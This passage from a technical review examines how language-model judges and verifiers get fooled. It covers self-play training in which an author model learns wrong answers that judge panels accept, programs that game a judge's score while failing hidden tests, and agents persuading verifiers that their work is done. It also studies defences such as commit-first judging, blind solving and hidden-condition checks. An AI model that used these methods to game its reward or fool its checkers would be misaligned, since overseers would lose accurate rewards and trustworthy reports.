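Every judge got worse, including judges from other developers and one with more than three times as many parameters, so the attack did not depend only on a quirk of the author's own weights. Llama's result is less alarming than its drop in discrimination suggests, because more than half of that drop came from rejecting correct answers rather than accepting wrong ones. Llama accepted 75% of correct answers before training and 65% after (calculated by adding its discrimination to its false-acceptance rate).

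The panel accepts an answer only if all three members do. After training, it accepted 55% of wrong answers in one run, barely fewer than Llama alone, and averaged 65% over three runs. If the members' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 47% in that first run (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918), so overlapping errors raised its acceptance rate by about 8 points. The larger problem was that each member accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

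Judges' errors can overlap even if the judges share only a tendency to accept plausible answers. Suppose that half of the wrong answers are convincing, and that each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers, and if acceptances were independent, all three would accept 12.5%. But all three accept 0.9³ = 73% of the convincing answers and 0.1% of the others, or about 36% overall. If an author learns to write only convincing answers, all three judges will accept 73% of its wrong ones.

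Zhou proves a general version of this. If every judge's probability of accepting an answer approaches 1 as the answer becomes more plausible, then so does the panel's, however many judges it has. The proof assumes that an author can keep making wrong answers more plausible, but real authors may be unable to do this. Still, when Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the panel's false-acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73%. The rate for Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

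Other work has found that a panel of judges provides fewer independent opinions than it has members, even when no author has been trained to fool it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to between 2 and 2.5 independent votes on questions about whether one statement follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that its ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and found that using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors. Neither result isolates anchoring, because models that learned the same misconceptions would also agree too often.

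### Committing first and solving blind

Zhou then changed how the judge decides. One prompt told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the candidate when uncertain. This is still show-and-score, because the judge does not have to write down its own answer. The commit-first prompt also shows the candidate, but the judge must write "My answer:" followed by its answer before comparing, and Zhou counts the candidate as accepted only if it matches the judge's answer. In blind solving, the judge never sees the candidate.

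| How Qwen3-4B judged the trained author's answers | Wrong answers accepted | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Show-and-score | 89% | 128 |
| Show-and-score, told to recompute | 71.9% | 128 |
| Commit-first, candidate in view | 1.2% | 128 |
| Blind solving | 1.0% | 1,319 |

Blind solving also accepted 97% of correct candidates, for a discrimination of 96 points. It accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers from before training, so self-play had not made the author any better at getting wrong answers past it.

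The commit-first figure of 1.2% is based on few cases. About 90 of the 128 candidates were wrong, so it corresponds to roughly one false acceptance. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, which is still far below 71.9%. Results from a second judge, Llama-3.1-8B, give some support. Its discrimination was 8 points when it scored candidates and 91 when it committed first, with a false-acceptance rate of 3.5% over three runs.

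Hiding the candidate seems to have added little, since Qwen3-4B committed to the correct answer 97% of the time with the candidate visible. GPT-4 did much worse in 2023, failing in 6 of 20 trials even when told to solve the problem first. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why, but one possible reason is that GPT-4 still chose the final verdict itself, whereas under Zhou's rule a judge that has written 75 cannot then accept 80.

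The low false-acceptance rates under the matching rule are informative only because the judge also accepted nearly all of the correct answers when it solved the problems without seeing the candidates. A judge that wrote down random numbers would almost never match a wrong candidate, so its false-acceptance rate would be close to zero, but it would also reject nearly every correct candidate.

### A ceiling on false acceptances

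Matching also comes with a guarantee. Take only the problems for which the candidate is wrong. A verifier that accepts only on a match can accept such a candidate only by giving the same wrong answer, so every false acceptance requires a mistake by the verifier itself. Where S is the verifier's answer and A is the wrong candidate:

P(S = A) ≤ P(S is wrong) = 1 − solve accuracy

A verifier that solves 93% of these problems gets 7% wrong, so it can accept at most 7% of the wrong candidates. It would accept that many only if every one of its wrong answers matched the candidate's. Two wrong answers to an arithmetic problem usually differ, which is why the rate at which Zhou's blind solver accepted wrong candidates stayed near 1%.

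Zhou tests for anchoring using a ceiling on the share of wrong candidates a model could accept if it solved each problem independently and compared answers. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so its ceiling was 7%, yet it accepted 71.9% of wrong candidates when told to recompute. On this reading, the candidate must have changed the outcome for at least about 65 of every 100 wrong answers.

The excess, Δ = 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649, also gives a minimum for how much the judge's answer depends on the candidate. The total variation distance between the judge's answer distributions with and without the candidate is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of answers. Seeing a wrong candidate can't raise the probability that the judge gives that answer by more than this distance, so the average distance is at least Δ. By Pinsker's inequality, a distance of Δ implies at least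 2Δ² nats of mutual information, which here is 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits per problem.

The ceiling depends on the judge's solve accuracy on problems with wrong candidates, which could be lower than the average because authors and judges tend to fail on the same hard problems. If the 93% is an average over all the test problems, Zhou's other figures are enough to check this. Blind solving accepts a correct candidate only if the judge solves the problem, so the judge solved 97% of the problems the author got right, which were about a fifth of the total. For the overall figure to be 93%, the judge must have solved about 92% of the rest, since 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.92 is about 0.93. The ceiling would then be 8%, which doesn't change the argument.

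A bigger difficulty is that the recomputing judge returned only a score, with no answer S, so the calculation has to treat each acceptance as if the judge had adopted the candidate's answer. A judge that accepted everything without reading it would have a false-acceptance rate of 100%, far above the ceiling, although no candidate had influenced it. A rate above the ceiling rules out independent solving followed by a strict comparison, but it does not distinguish anchoring from leniency or from a judge that never solved the problem.

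### Whether the judge had room to solve the problem

The scoring judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its prompt allowed only a structured record containing a score, a score for the reasoning and an explanation, in that order. A judge that fills in the fields in order gives its verdict before showing any work, as GPT-4 did in 2023. The standard prompt told the judge to solve the problem independently, but the format gave it no place to write out a solution before scoring. The recompute prompt repeated the instruction and had the same problem if it kept the same format.

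The solvers had a much larger token limit than the judge. In a replication with another author model, Qwen3-4B solved the problems blind with its reasoning mode on and a limit of 2,048 tokens, while the scoring judge again had 256. Zhou reports that blind solving reduced false acceptances by a factor of 60 to 120 on the same answers in this replication. Part of that reduction may come from the extra reasoning.

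In the main experiment, the commit-first judge must also have had room to reason before committing to an answer. It committed to the correct answer 97% of the time, whereas the same model got about 30% of the 128 problems right when it had to answer in the short format without reasoning.

The ceiling for a judge working in 256 tokens should therefore be based on its own solve accuracy in 256 tokens. If that accuracy is about 30%, as it was for the author in its similar format, the ceiling would be 70% over all the problems. It would be higher on the problems where the candidate answer is wrong, because the same model had already failed those under similar restrictions. A false-acceptance rate of 71.9% would then no longer be evidence of anchoring, since a judge that tried to solve each problem itself under these restrictions might repeat most of the author's mistakes.

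Zhou concludes that the candidate's influence causes the false acceptances, because the model and the visible candidate are the same in the recompute and commit-first tests. But the amount of work before the verdict and the acceptance rule also changed. The results are strong evidence that making this judge produce an answer works much better than asking it for a quick score, but weaker evidence that the candidate pulled the judge away from an answer it would otherwise have reached.

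Other studies have let judges reason at length while seeing the candidate answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as solvers and verifiers on nine sets of problems, including GSM8K, and allowed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Better solvers were generally more accurate verifiers, but they also accepted more wrong answers from themselves or models in the same family. For answers from other families, false acceptances fell slightly as solve accuracy rose. More reasoning evidently doesn't eliminate false acceptances. Anchoring could explain this pattern, but so could shared error, since a strong model would often repeat its remaining mistakes if it solved the problems again from scratch. Lu and colleagues did not compare these verdicts with blind solving, which could have helped separate the two explanations.

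The judges in Lin and colleagues' study also reasoned before giving their verdicts, and many of the wrong answers they accepted were to questions they had solved themselves. This is better evidence that candidate answers have some influence.

A short token limit does little harm if the judge doesn't have to solve the problem itself. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), judges received the true answer along with the candidate answer. Qwen3-4B's verdicts were right 87.6% of the time with a limit of 10 tokens and 87.8% with a limit of 8,192, averaged over eight sets of questions. This fits the suspicion that Zhou's scoring judge lacked an answer to compare with, rather than the ability to compare.

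A cleaner experiment would keep the model, reasoning mode, token limit, problems and candidates the same, and separately vary whether the judge sees the candidate, whether it must write an answer before its verdict, and whether the judge or a program makes the final comparison. The most useful missing case is show-and-score with 2,048 tokens of reasoning before the score. If false acceptances fell to a few per cent, the short limit would explain most of Zhou's result. If they stayed near 70% on problems that the judge reliably solves alone under the same limit, that would be strong evidence of anchoring.

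*The Civilization Framework* (2026) has a design closer to this, with preregistered hypotheses. An agent receives the same wrong claim either before it answers or after it has sealed its own answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in training, recommends always reporting the judge's output limit.

### Choosing the best of 16 programs

Zhou's experiment on code avoids some of these problems. The judge had 12,288 tokens for its verdict. It still gave a verdict after committing to its own solution, because two correct programs can look very different, which makes an exact match useless as a test. The comparison still isn't perfectly even, since the judge got another 24,576 tokens to write its solution when it committed first.

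This experiment involves no training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks. A judge selected the program it rated highest, and hidden tests checked whether that program worked. The gap is again the share of selected programs that the judge accepted minus the share that passed the tests. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap rose from 20 percentage points with one program per problem to 59 with 16. The share of selected programs that worked barely changed, from 27% to 29%.

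Selection has this effect because it gives the judge 16 chances to make a mistake. If the judge accepts each wrong program with probability 10%, independently, and all 16 are wrong, it accepts at least one with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. A false-acceptance rate that looks harmless for single answers can therefore be far too high when a system keeps the highest-scoring answer.

Committing first had opposite effects on the two judges that Zhou tested both ways:

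| Judge | Score only | Sketch an algorithm first | Write a full program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 points | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 30.8 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 points | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 22.5 | 19.7 |

For the 8B judge, committing first cut the gap by 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 24. This 40% reduction is modest compared with the one on GSM8K. Programming is harder than grade-school arithmetic, so the judge's own solutions are less reliable. The scoring judge also had room to reason this time, so committing first may have helped less.

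Zhou attributes the 1.7B judge's result to its own solutions, most of which are wrong. A judge with a wrong solution may reject working programs and prefer those that share its mistake. But the increase of 5 points is small, and the original gap varied by nearly 4 points when Zhou regenerated the programs with other random seeds. It is safer to say that committing did not help this judge than to say that it did harm.

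Zhou describes this as a capability threshold, where committing helps judges that can solve the task and hurts those that can't. The direction of the effect makes sense, and Lin and colleagues found a similar threshold for self-reference, at about 50% solve accuracy. But the 4B and 14B judges have no score-only result to compare with, so the evidence for a benefit comes from the 8B judge alone. The 1.7B model also wrote all the candidates. Its own solutions would tend to repeat the candidates' mistakes, so its failure could be due to shared authorship as well as low ability. Having a 1.7B model from another family judge the same programs would help separate these two causes.

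The wording of the prompt can matter more than committing to an answer first. With a strict prompt, Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of minus 11 points because it rejected nearly everything, including most of the programs that worked. With a lenient prompt, the gap was plus 72 points on the same programs. Much of a judge's gap can therefore reflect its standard for acceptance rather than whether it solved the problem or was anchored.

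### When the judge commits to its own mistake

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) is the only direct reply to Zhou so far. It tests a stronger judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on four small Python tasks. Gozel describes Zhou's commit-first prompt as showing the judge only the question at first, but Zhou left the candidate in view. In Gozel's version, the judge solves each task once before any scoring, and candidates are then compared with that solution. This is closer to what Lin and colleagues call self-reference than to Zhou's prompt.

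Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote eight programs per round for twelve rounds, with the best two from each round as the starting point for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests that the search could use, and half from the judge. Gozel counted a program as gamed if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a separate set of hidden tests. On two of the tasks Sonnet 5 wrote correct programs from the start, so there was nothing to game. The results on the other two were:

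| Task | Standard judge, two runs | Judge with its own earlier solution, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 gamed | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 of 96 gamed | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the winning program joined the intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4), which don't touch. The standard judge identified the line responsible, described what it did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. On the second task, the judge's own solution accepted badly written durations it should have rejected. In one run, selection apparently reproduced this mistake. The programs ended up passing two thirds of the hidden tests, exactly the same share as the judge's solution, while the score was 0.99.

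Gozel also asked each judge to solve the tasks three times from scratch. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task only once, so missing knowledge may explain why it praised the faulty line. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the interval task all three times, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it with the standard prompt. Neither model solved the duration task.

This also makes the success on the interval task look less secure. Opus 4.8 committed to a single solution for each run, and Gozel logged that solution in only one run, where it was correct. If the model solves the task one time in three, it would commit to a correct solution in both runs only one time in nine. Three attempts are far too few to establish the rate, but another pair of runs could easily have gone worse. Using the most common answer from several attempts would reduce this risk only if the judge reached the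 correct answer more often than any particular wrong one.

Testing the judge on a sample of tasks beforehand cost between 3 and 15 pence per judge in Gozel's experiment, but it requires hidden tests or known answers for those tasks. Gozel also examined the default judge prompts in eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found that none of the 24 relevant prompts made the judge commit to its own answer first. Nine instructed it to work step by step while it could see the candidate answer. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has a commercial interest in finding faults, but has published the programs, tests and run records needed to check the counts.

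This tests the same idea on different tasks, so it is not a replication. No other team appears to have repeated Zhou's self-play experiment or the comparison between 71.9% and 1.2%.

### Blind solving as the training reward

Preventing the author from learning bad answers is more useful than detecting them after training, so Zhou ran the loop again with blind solving in place of the judge's score. An answer earned a reward only if it matched the verifier's own. Over three runs, the verifier accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and its discrimination stayed between 91 and 95 points. Blind solving kept the reward accurate, but the author's accuracy at arithmetic hardly changed, at least in such short runs.

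Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both author and scoring judge. The judge accepted 65% of answers at the start. The acceptance rate rose to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs and ended at 60% and 64% in the other two. Accuracy stayed between 23% and 25% in all five. Self-play therefore doesn't always lead an author to wrong answers that the judge accepts.

In two of the inflated runs, Zhou had Qwen3-4B judge Gemma's answers too, and its false-acceptance rate rose from 35% to 62% in one and 64% in the other. In one of the two runs without inflation, which serve as controls, the rate fell slightly, to 31%. Gemma's answers also grew longer in the inflated runs, where the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to over 40%. Qwen's convincing mistakes had become shorter, so Gemma and Qwen may have learned different ways to get wrong answers accepted.

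With Qwen3-4B as a blind solver providing the reward, acceptance matched Gemma's accuracy almost exactly in all three runs. Two of five runs with the ordinary judge also showed no inflation, so three such runs in a row would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The limit on false acceptances is stronger evidence, because a blind solver accepts a wrong answer only when its own answer is also wrong, and this one is right 93% of the time.

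Longer training could be riskier, particularly if the author and the solver are the same model and change together. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model eventually learned to give almost the same final answer to every question, which earned a high reward while accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that several rewards that models generate for themselves all eventually collapsed, the most stable by about 1,000 steps. Zhou's runs with blind solving as the reward lasted at most 192 steps.

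A fixed solver from another model family, like the one in the Gemma experiment, prevents the author and solver from drifting together. The author can still learn the solver's mistakes, up to the ceiling, which is at most 7% or 8% of wrong answers on grade-school arithmetic. On problems that the solver gets right only half the time, the ceiling would be half of wrong answers.

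## Hiding the draft, the reasoning or the final answer

Blind solving hides the whole candidate and works only when answers are easy to compare, which rules out biographies, long lists and most programs. For these tasks, developers can hide one part of the candidate and show the rest. Experiments that hide different parts also give some idea of which part anchors the verifier.

### Checking a draft without looking at it

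Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own factual writing in four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, for instance, it writes a list that begins with Hillary Clinton.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions to test the claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
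3. It answers those questions. (She was born in Chicago.)
4. It revises the draft to fit its answers, and removes her from the list.

The versions of the method differ in whether the model can see the draft at the third step. In the *joint* version, a single prompt produces both the check questions and their answers, so the draft stays visible. In the *two-step* version, a new prompt contains the questions but not the draft. The *factored* version gives each question its own prompt, which also hides the answers to the other questions. In *factor and revise*, the model also compares each answer with the draft in a separate step before the final revision.

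The team used Llama 65B, an open model with no training in following instructions, so the figures are mainly of historical interest:

| Version | Correct names, Wikidata lists | Correct names, Wikipedia category lists | Supported facts, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint (draft in view) | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step (draft hidden) | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored (draft hidden) | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
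| Factor and revise | – | – | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped on every task, but it improved the biographies by only 2.9 points over the joint version. Adding an explicit comparison, which requires the model to see the draft, improved them by another 7.7 points, so the comparison helped the biographies more than hiding the draft did. However, the comparison step failed when one user tried the solar-panel problem.

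If the draft anchors the model, hiding it should remove more wrong names, and on the Wikidata lists it did. The 56 drafts contained about 165 wrong names. The joint version left about 55 of them and the two-step version 38, with nearly the same number of correct names (23 and 21). On the category lists, the joint version left about 93 wrong names and the factored version 84, a small difference. But the joint version kept only 17 correct names, while the factored version kept 29. (These averages imply a precision of about 25% for the factored version, slightly above the reported 22%.) Anchoring doesn't explain why a visible draft would make a model throw out its own correct answers. With so few correct names, chance may explain some of this difference.

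The wording of a question can also reveal the draft's claim to the verifier. A yes/no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" contains the claim under test, while the open question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" leaves it out. On the category lists, the factored version reached a precision of 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. In the joint version, both kinds gave 15%, perhaps because the claim was in the model's context anyway. Dhuliawala and colleagues also give examples in which ChatGPT agreed with the claim in a yes/no question whether it was true or false.

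The model could correctly answer questions about many of the facts that its drafts got wrong. Only about 17% of the names in its Wikidata lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. This gap explains why separate questions can catch mistakes that the same model has just made, but it does not measure anchoring, because writing a long list is a different task from answering one question.

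The second step is a weak point because the model chooses the questions with the draft in view and never checks a claim it doesn't ask about. A question can also be about a different fact from the claim it is meant to check. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the comparison step with a draft that says the United States annexed Texas in 1845 and a check question about when Texas seceded from Mexico. The model answers 1836, and the comparison is then supposed to report an inconsistency. But both dates are right, because Texas was an independent republic in between, so this check would reject a true sentence.

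Hiding the draft can't give a model knowledge it lacks. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this problem in engineering, where a model that answers the check questions from memory may confirm its own mistakes.

### Hiding the reasoning

When a question has a short answer, a judge can see that answer without the reasoning behind it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, compared judges with and without access to the reasoning. Three Qwen3 models and the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 answered questions from two factual sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. Ten models judged the answers, replying "certain" if they were sure that an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a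 rejection may mean only that the judge was unsure.

The study reports wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers. Dividing by the share of answers that were wrong gives the false-acceptance rate. The results for five of the judges on 500 items from Natural Questions, first with the reasoning hidden and then with it shown, were:

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | DeepSeek's wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
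|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 35 → 10 points | 23% → 91% | 51 → 8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 92% | 13 → 4 points | 34% → 98% | 57 → 1 point |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 58 → 54 points | 17% → 87% | 77 → 9 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 46 → 52 points | 18% → 94% | 61 → 5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 62 → 48 points | 12% → 63% | 80 → 15 points |

The weak judges accepted far more wrong answers when they could see the reasoning. The questions and answers were the same in both conditions, so the judges' lack of knowledge alone can't explain the increase.

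The stronger judges became stricter when they read Qwen3-8B's reasoning, which Tu and colleagues take as a sign that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence. But of the five judges, only DeepSeek-V3.1 became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, by about 5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became worse at this, and went from rejecting 9% of correct answers to rejecting 44%. Its share of correct verdicts still rose from 76% to 84%, but more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge could raise that share just by rejecting more.

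DeepSeek's reasoning misled every judge in the table, including DeepSeek itself. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers when given only the answers and 87% when also given the reasoning. Discrimination fell to between 1 and 15 points. The reasoning made the judges much more likely to accept wrong answers without helping them identify the right ones, so it influenced them more than its value as evidence justified.

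Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning is plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. Hesitation may also matter, because a strong judge can treat it as a sign that the answer is wrong, and a more confident model shows less of it. In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B is asked when Toyota first came to the United States. It considers 1957, the correct answer, and then settles on 1958.

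The size of the effect on weak judges is uncertain. In a separate experiment on Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B answered 37% of the questions correctly instead of 23%, so the sample or the prompt must have differed. Showing the answerer's reasoning raised the Qwen3-8B judge's false acceptances only from 42% to 49% and lowered the Qwen3-32B judge's from 68% to 52%. When Qwen3-32B wrote the answers, showing the reasoning raised the Qwen3-8B judge's rate from 45% to 73%.

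The mathematical results are harder to interpret because Qwen3-8B answered about 94% of the GSM8K problems correctly, which left only 30 wrong answers. A better test is a balanced set of 70 correct and 70 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. Qwen3-8B accepted 53% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 84% with it. GPT-4o was hardly misled, accepting one of the 70 wrong answers without the reasoning and six with it.

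Tu and colleagues also edited the reasoning. They inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, including one about the length of the Earth's orbit and one about the number of bones in the human body, and left the final answer alone. On a set in which 45% of the answers were correct, the judges accepted these shares of all answers:

| Judge | Reasoning hidden | Original reasoning | Irrelevant sentences at the start | Irrelevant sentences at the end |
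|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 91% | 61% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 49% | 18% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 24% | 1% | 2% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly everything, including almost all of the correct answers. Tu and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the fluency of the reasoning. But the inserted sentences don't only make the text less fluent. A passage about bones in an answer about Toyota is also a reason to suspect that something has gone wrong. The verdicts changed greatly even though the answers stayed the same. Making the inserted sentences false usually lowered acceptance further, but adding more false sentences had no consistent effect.

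These judges had to answer immediately, without reasoning first, much like the scoring judge in Zhou's self-play experiment. A judge that worked through the question first might better resist a bad argument, though the results of Lin and colleagues suggest that reasoning first does not guarantee this.

Hiding the reasoning requires no extra resources, and it keeps the verifier from rejecting a correct answer because the argument for it is flawed. But Qwen3-8B still accepted half of its own wrong answers when it was shown only the answers. Some of these errors may come from anchoring on the answer and others from a lack of knowledge, and the experiment can't separate the two.

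### Hiding a condition and working backwards

The opposite experiment would show the judge the reasoning and remove the conclusion. There seem to be few, if any, direct tests of this. They are also awkward to design, because the reasoning usually gives the conclusion away. For example, a judge that reads "The rise and the cut cancel out, so the price is still" can easily infer the missing 80.

Researchers have had more success keeping the final answer and hiding part of the problem instead. In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) add the candidate answer to the problem as a known fact, replace one of the problem's numbers with X, and ask the model to find X. If the candidate is right, the model should recover the original number.

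For the jacket problem, with its correct answer of 75 pounds and the wrong answer of 80, the backward calculations give:

| Hidden number | True value | Value recovered from 75 | Value recovered from 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original price | 80 pounds | 80 pounds | 85.33 pounds |
| Rise | 25% | 25% | 33.3% |
| Cut | 25% | 25% | 20% |

A verifier can't pass this check merely by agreeing that the final price is 80 pounds, because it has to produce the original price, which it can't see. If it assumes that 80 is right and calculates correctly, it gets 85.33, which exposes the mistake. Under show-and-score, the same assumption would have led it to accept 80.

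The check does not protect against shared errors. A verifier that treats the two percentages as cancelling out will calculate that a jacket costing 80 pounds now must have cost 80 pounds before. That matches the hidden number, so the wrong answer passes. The verifier must also be able to solve the reversed problem, which can be harder than the original.

Some numbers in a problem can't be recovered even from a correct answer. Weng and colleagues give the example of a woman who works on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, in a problem that asks how much she earned at the weekend. The answer doesn't depend on her hours on Friday. The same happens when a problem discards information. If 50 eggs fill four boxes of twelve, the answer "four full boxes" fits any number of eggs from 48 to 59. Weng and colleagues therefore hide each number in turn and count how many are recovered correctly, instead of relying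 on a single number.

In the main experiment, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 wrote five candidate answers to each problem and attempted each backward question ten times. The method selected the candidate with the most matches. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 60.8% for ordinary step-by-step answers to 65.1%, but the ordinary method had only one attempt at each problem. Taking the most common of several answers, without any backward check, gave 78.0%. Using the backward check to choose between the two most common answers raised accuracy to 78.3%, a gain of about four problems in the test set.

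The backward check did better than chance on the 601 problems whose candidates included the correct answer and at least one wrong one. It picked the correct answer 58.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for a random choice. But the study used the check only to rank candidates, not to accept or reject them individually, so it gives no false-acceptance rate. The benefits also depended on model size, and the smallest models gained little or did worse.

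For problems without suitable numbers to hide, Weng and colleagues instead ask the model whether the conditions, including the candidate answer, are true or false. A verifier can pass that check by agreeing. On the arithmetic problems, where the team tried both methods, hiding a number generally worked better. This fits the argument about agreement, but Weng and colleagues suggest instead that a missing number gives the model a more definite goal.

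*Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) simplifies the method of Weng and colleagues, who have a model rewrite the question and answer as a statement, which can introduce mistakes. The later version inserts the candidate answer into a fixed template instead. It also combines the backward results with how often the model reached each answer by solving the question forward. The two signals complement each other, since repeated forward solutions can share a mistake that the backward calculation reveals.

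### Trying to refute the answer

Proof by contradiction also starts from the candidate answer, but the verifier sees the whole problem. It assumes that the answer is right and looks for a conflict. If the jacket now costs 80 pounds, the shop must have taken 20 pounds off the original price of 100 pounds. That is a cut of 20%, but the cut stated in the problem is 25%, so the answer is wrong.

*S²R* (2025), a paper on training language models to check and correct themselves, compares two forms of verification. One solves the problem again, and the other, called confirmative verification, tests the answer from a different angle. Solving again gave more accurate verdicts overall but leaned towards calling answers correct, while confirmative verification was more balanced. The paper suggests that solving again has this bias because the earlier solution influences the new one.

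Qian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SVSR*, report the same pattern for a model that reasons about images and text, where the alternative to solving again is proof by contradiction. They describe the pattern in very similar terms and give no figures for the comparison, so the paper adds little independent support.

Solving the problem again can give more accurate verdicts without being the better check. When most candidate answers are correct, a bias towards "correct" raises accuracy even if the verifier misses many errors. For example, the verifier that always deferred to a 95% accurate author was right 95% of the time but caught none of the author's errors.

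In both studies, the model could see its earlier solution when it solved the problem again. If that solution caused the bias, hiding it should remove the bias, but neither comparison includes a condition where it is hidden. A visible answer can also undermine proof by contradiction, because a model can reason backwards to the 80 pounds, as described earlier, and find no conflict. Hiding the 25% would make this harder, which is an advantage of Weng and colleagues' method.

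Getting a model to look for contradictions is also difficult. Both studies found that models tended to solve the problem again regardless of the prompt. Qian and colleagues randomly alternated the two methods in their training examples. After training, their model detected 69% of its own errors, up from 48%. That gain may come from the training as a whole, so it is not evidence for proof by contradiction in particular.

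### Hiding the program from the tester

Tests are the usual way to check a program, and a language model can write them from a description of the task, the program or both. Suppose a program should calculate the jacket's final price but returns the original price of 80 pounds. A test written from the description will require 75 pounds, and the program will fail it. A model that reads the program may treat 80 as the intended result and write a test that the faulty program passes.

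*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) is designed to measure this effect. It compares five kinds of prompt, including some with correct code and some with incorrect code, and records how accurate the resulting tests are, how much of the code they exercise and how many bugs they find. It also measures the share of tests written from incorrect code that the same code passes, which is close to a false-acceptance rate, with the test in place of the verdict. The study also varies how far the code departs from a correct program, and examines whether code written by a model misleads the tester more than code the researchers constructed.

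Hiding the program from a tester also hides which unusual cases the code handles badly. A sensible compromise is to work out the expected results from the description first, then use the code only to choose further inputs.

Two recent systems for AI agents, which use tools and change files over many steps, build in barriers of this kind. In *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes "skills", which are instructions for performing a type of task. A separate session writes the tests. It receives the task, the working environment and facts from public sources, such as the number of rows in a well-known dataset, but not the skill under test. The agent then revises the skill in response to failures, for up to three rounds. The barrier works in only one direction, because the tester never sees the skill but the agent learns from the tests, and could come to write skills that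 pass only because of what the tests miss.

Yan and colleagues say they keep information apart mainly to stop the hidden benchmark answers from leaking into the skills, so any protection from anchoring is a by-product. With OpenSkill's skills, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 43.6% of the tasks in SkillsBench, a benchmark for agents, compared with 34.7% for the best automated alternative and 25.5% without skills. GPT-5.2 improved by a similar amount. But none of the alternatives searched the web for knowledge or built its own tests, so either difference could account for the gain. OpenSkill's own tests covered 88.9% of what the hidden benchmark tests were meant to check, which is evidence that they were good but doesn't show whether a tester that had seen the skill would have done worse.

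Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, have a reason closer to anchoring. They want to prevent an agent from narrowing its own goal, for example by persuading the verifier that the work is complete once the supplied tests pass. Their system divides the checking of the agent's finished work among six model roles. The role that lists the requirements for success sees only the task and some information about the files as they were before the agent started. It doesn't see the agent's answer, the agent's account of what it did, the record of its actions or the finished files.

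The other roles need to see more, because one extracts claims from the agent's answer and record, and others run checks on the finished files. A flawed step in the agent's account counts against the claims that depend on it, but it can't by itself refute the final result, which has to meet the separate list of requirements. This avoids rejecting correct work because of a bad explanation, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done when it read Qwen3-8B's reasoning.

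Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of computer tasks, with five recorded attempts at each. For 36 tasks, some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The system ranked a successful attempt first on 30 of these tasks, compared with 24 for a method in which the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the recorded attempts. However, the system can rank several attempts equally, and it received credit if any attempt tied for first had succeeded. A system that ranked all five equally would get credit for every task. Choosing at random among the tied attempts could therefore succeed on fewer than 30 tasks.

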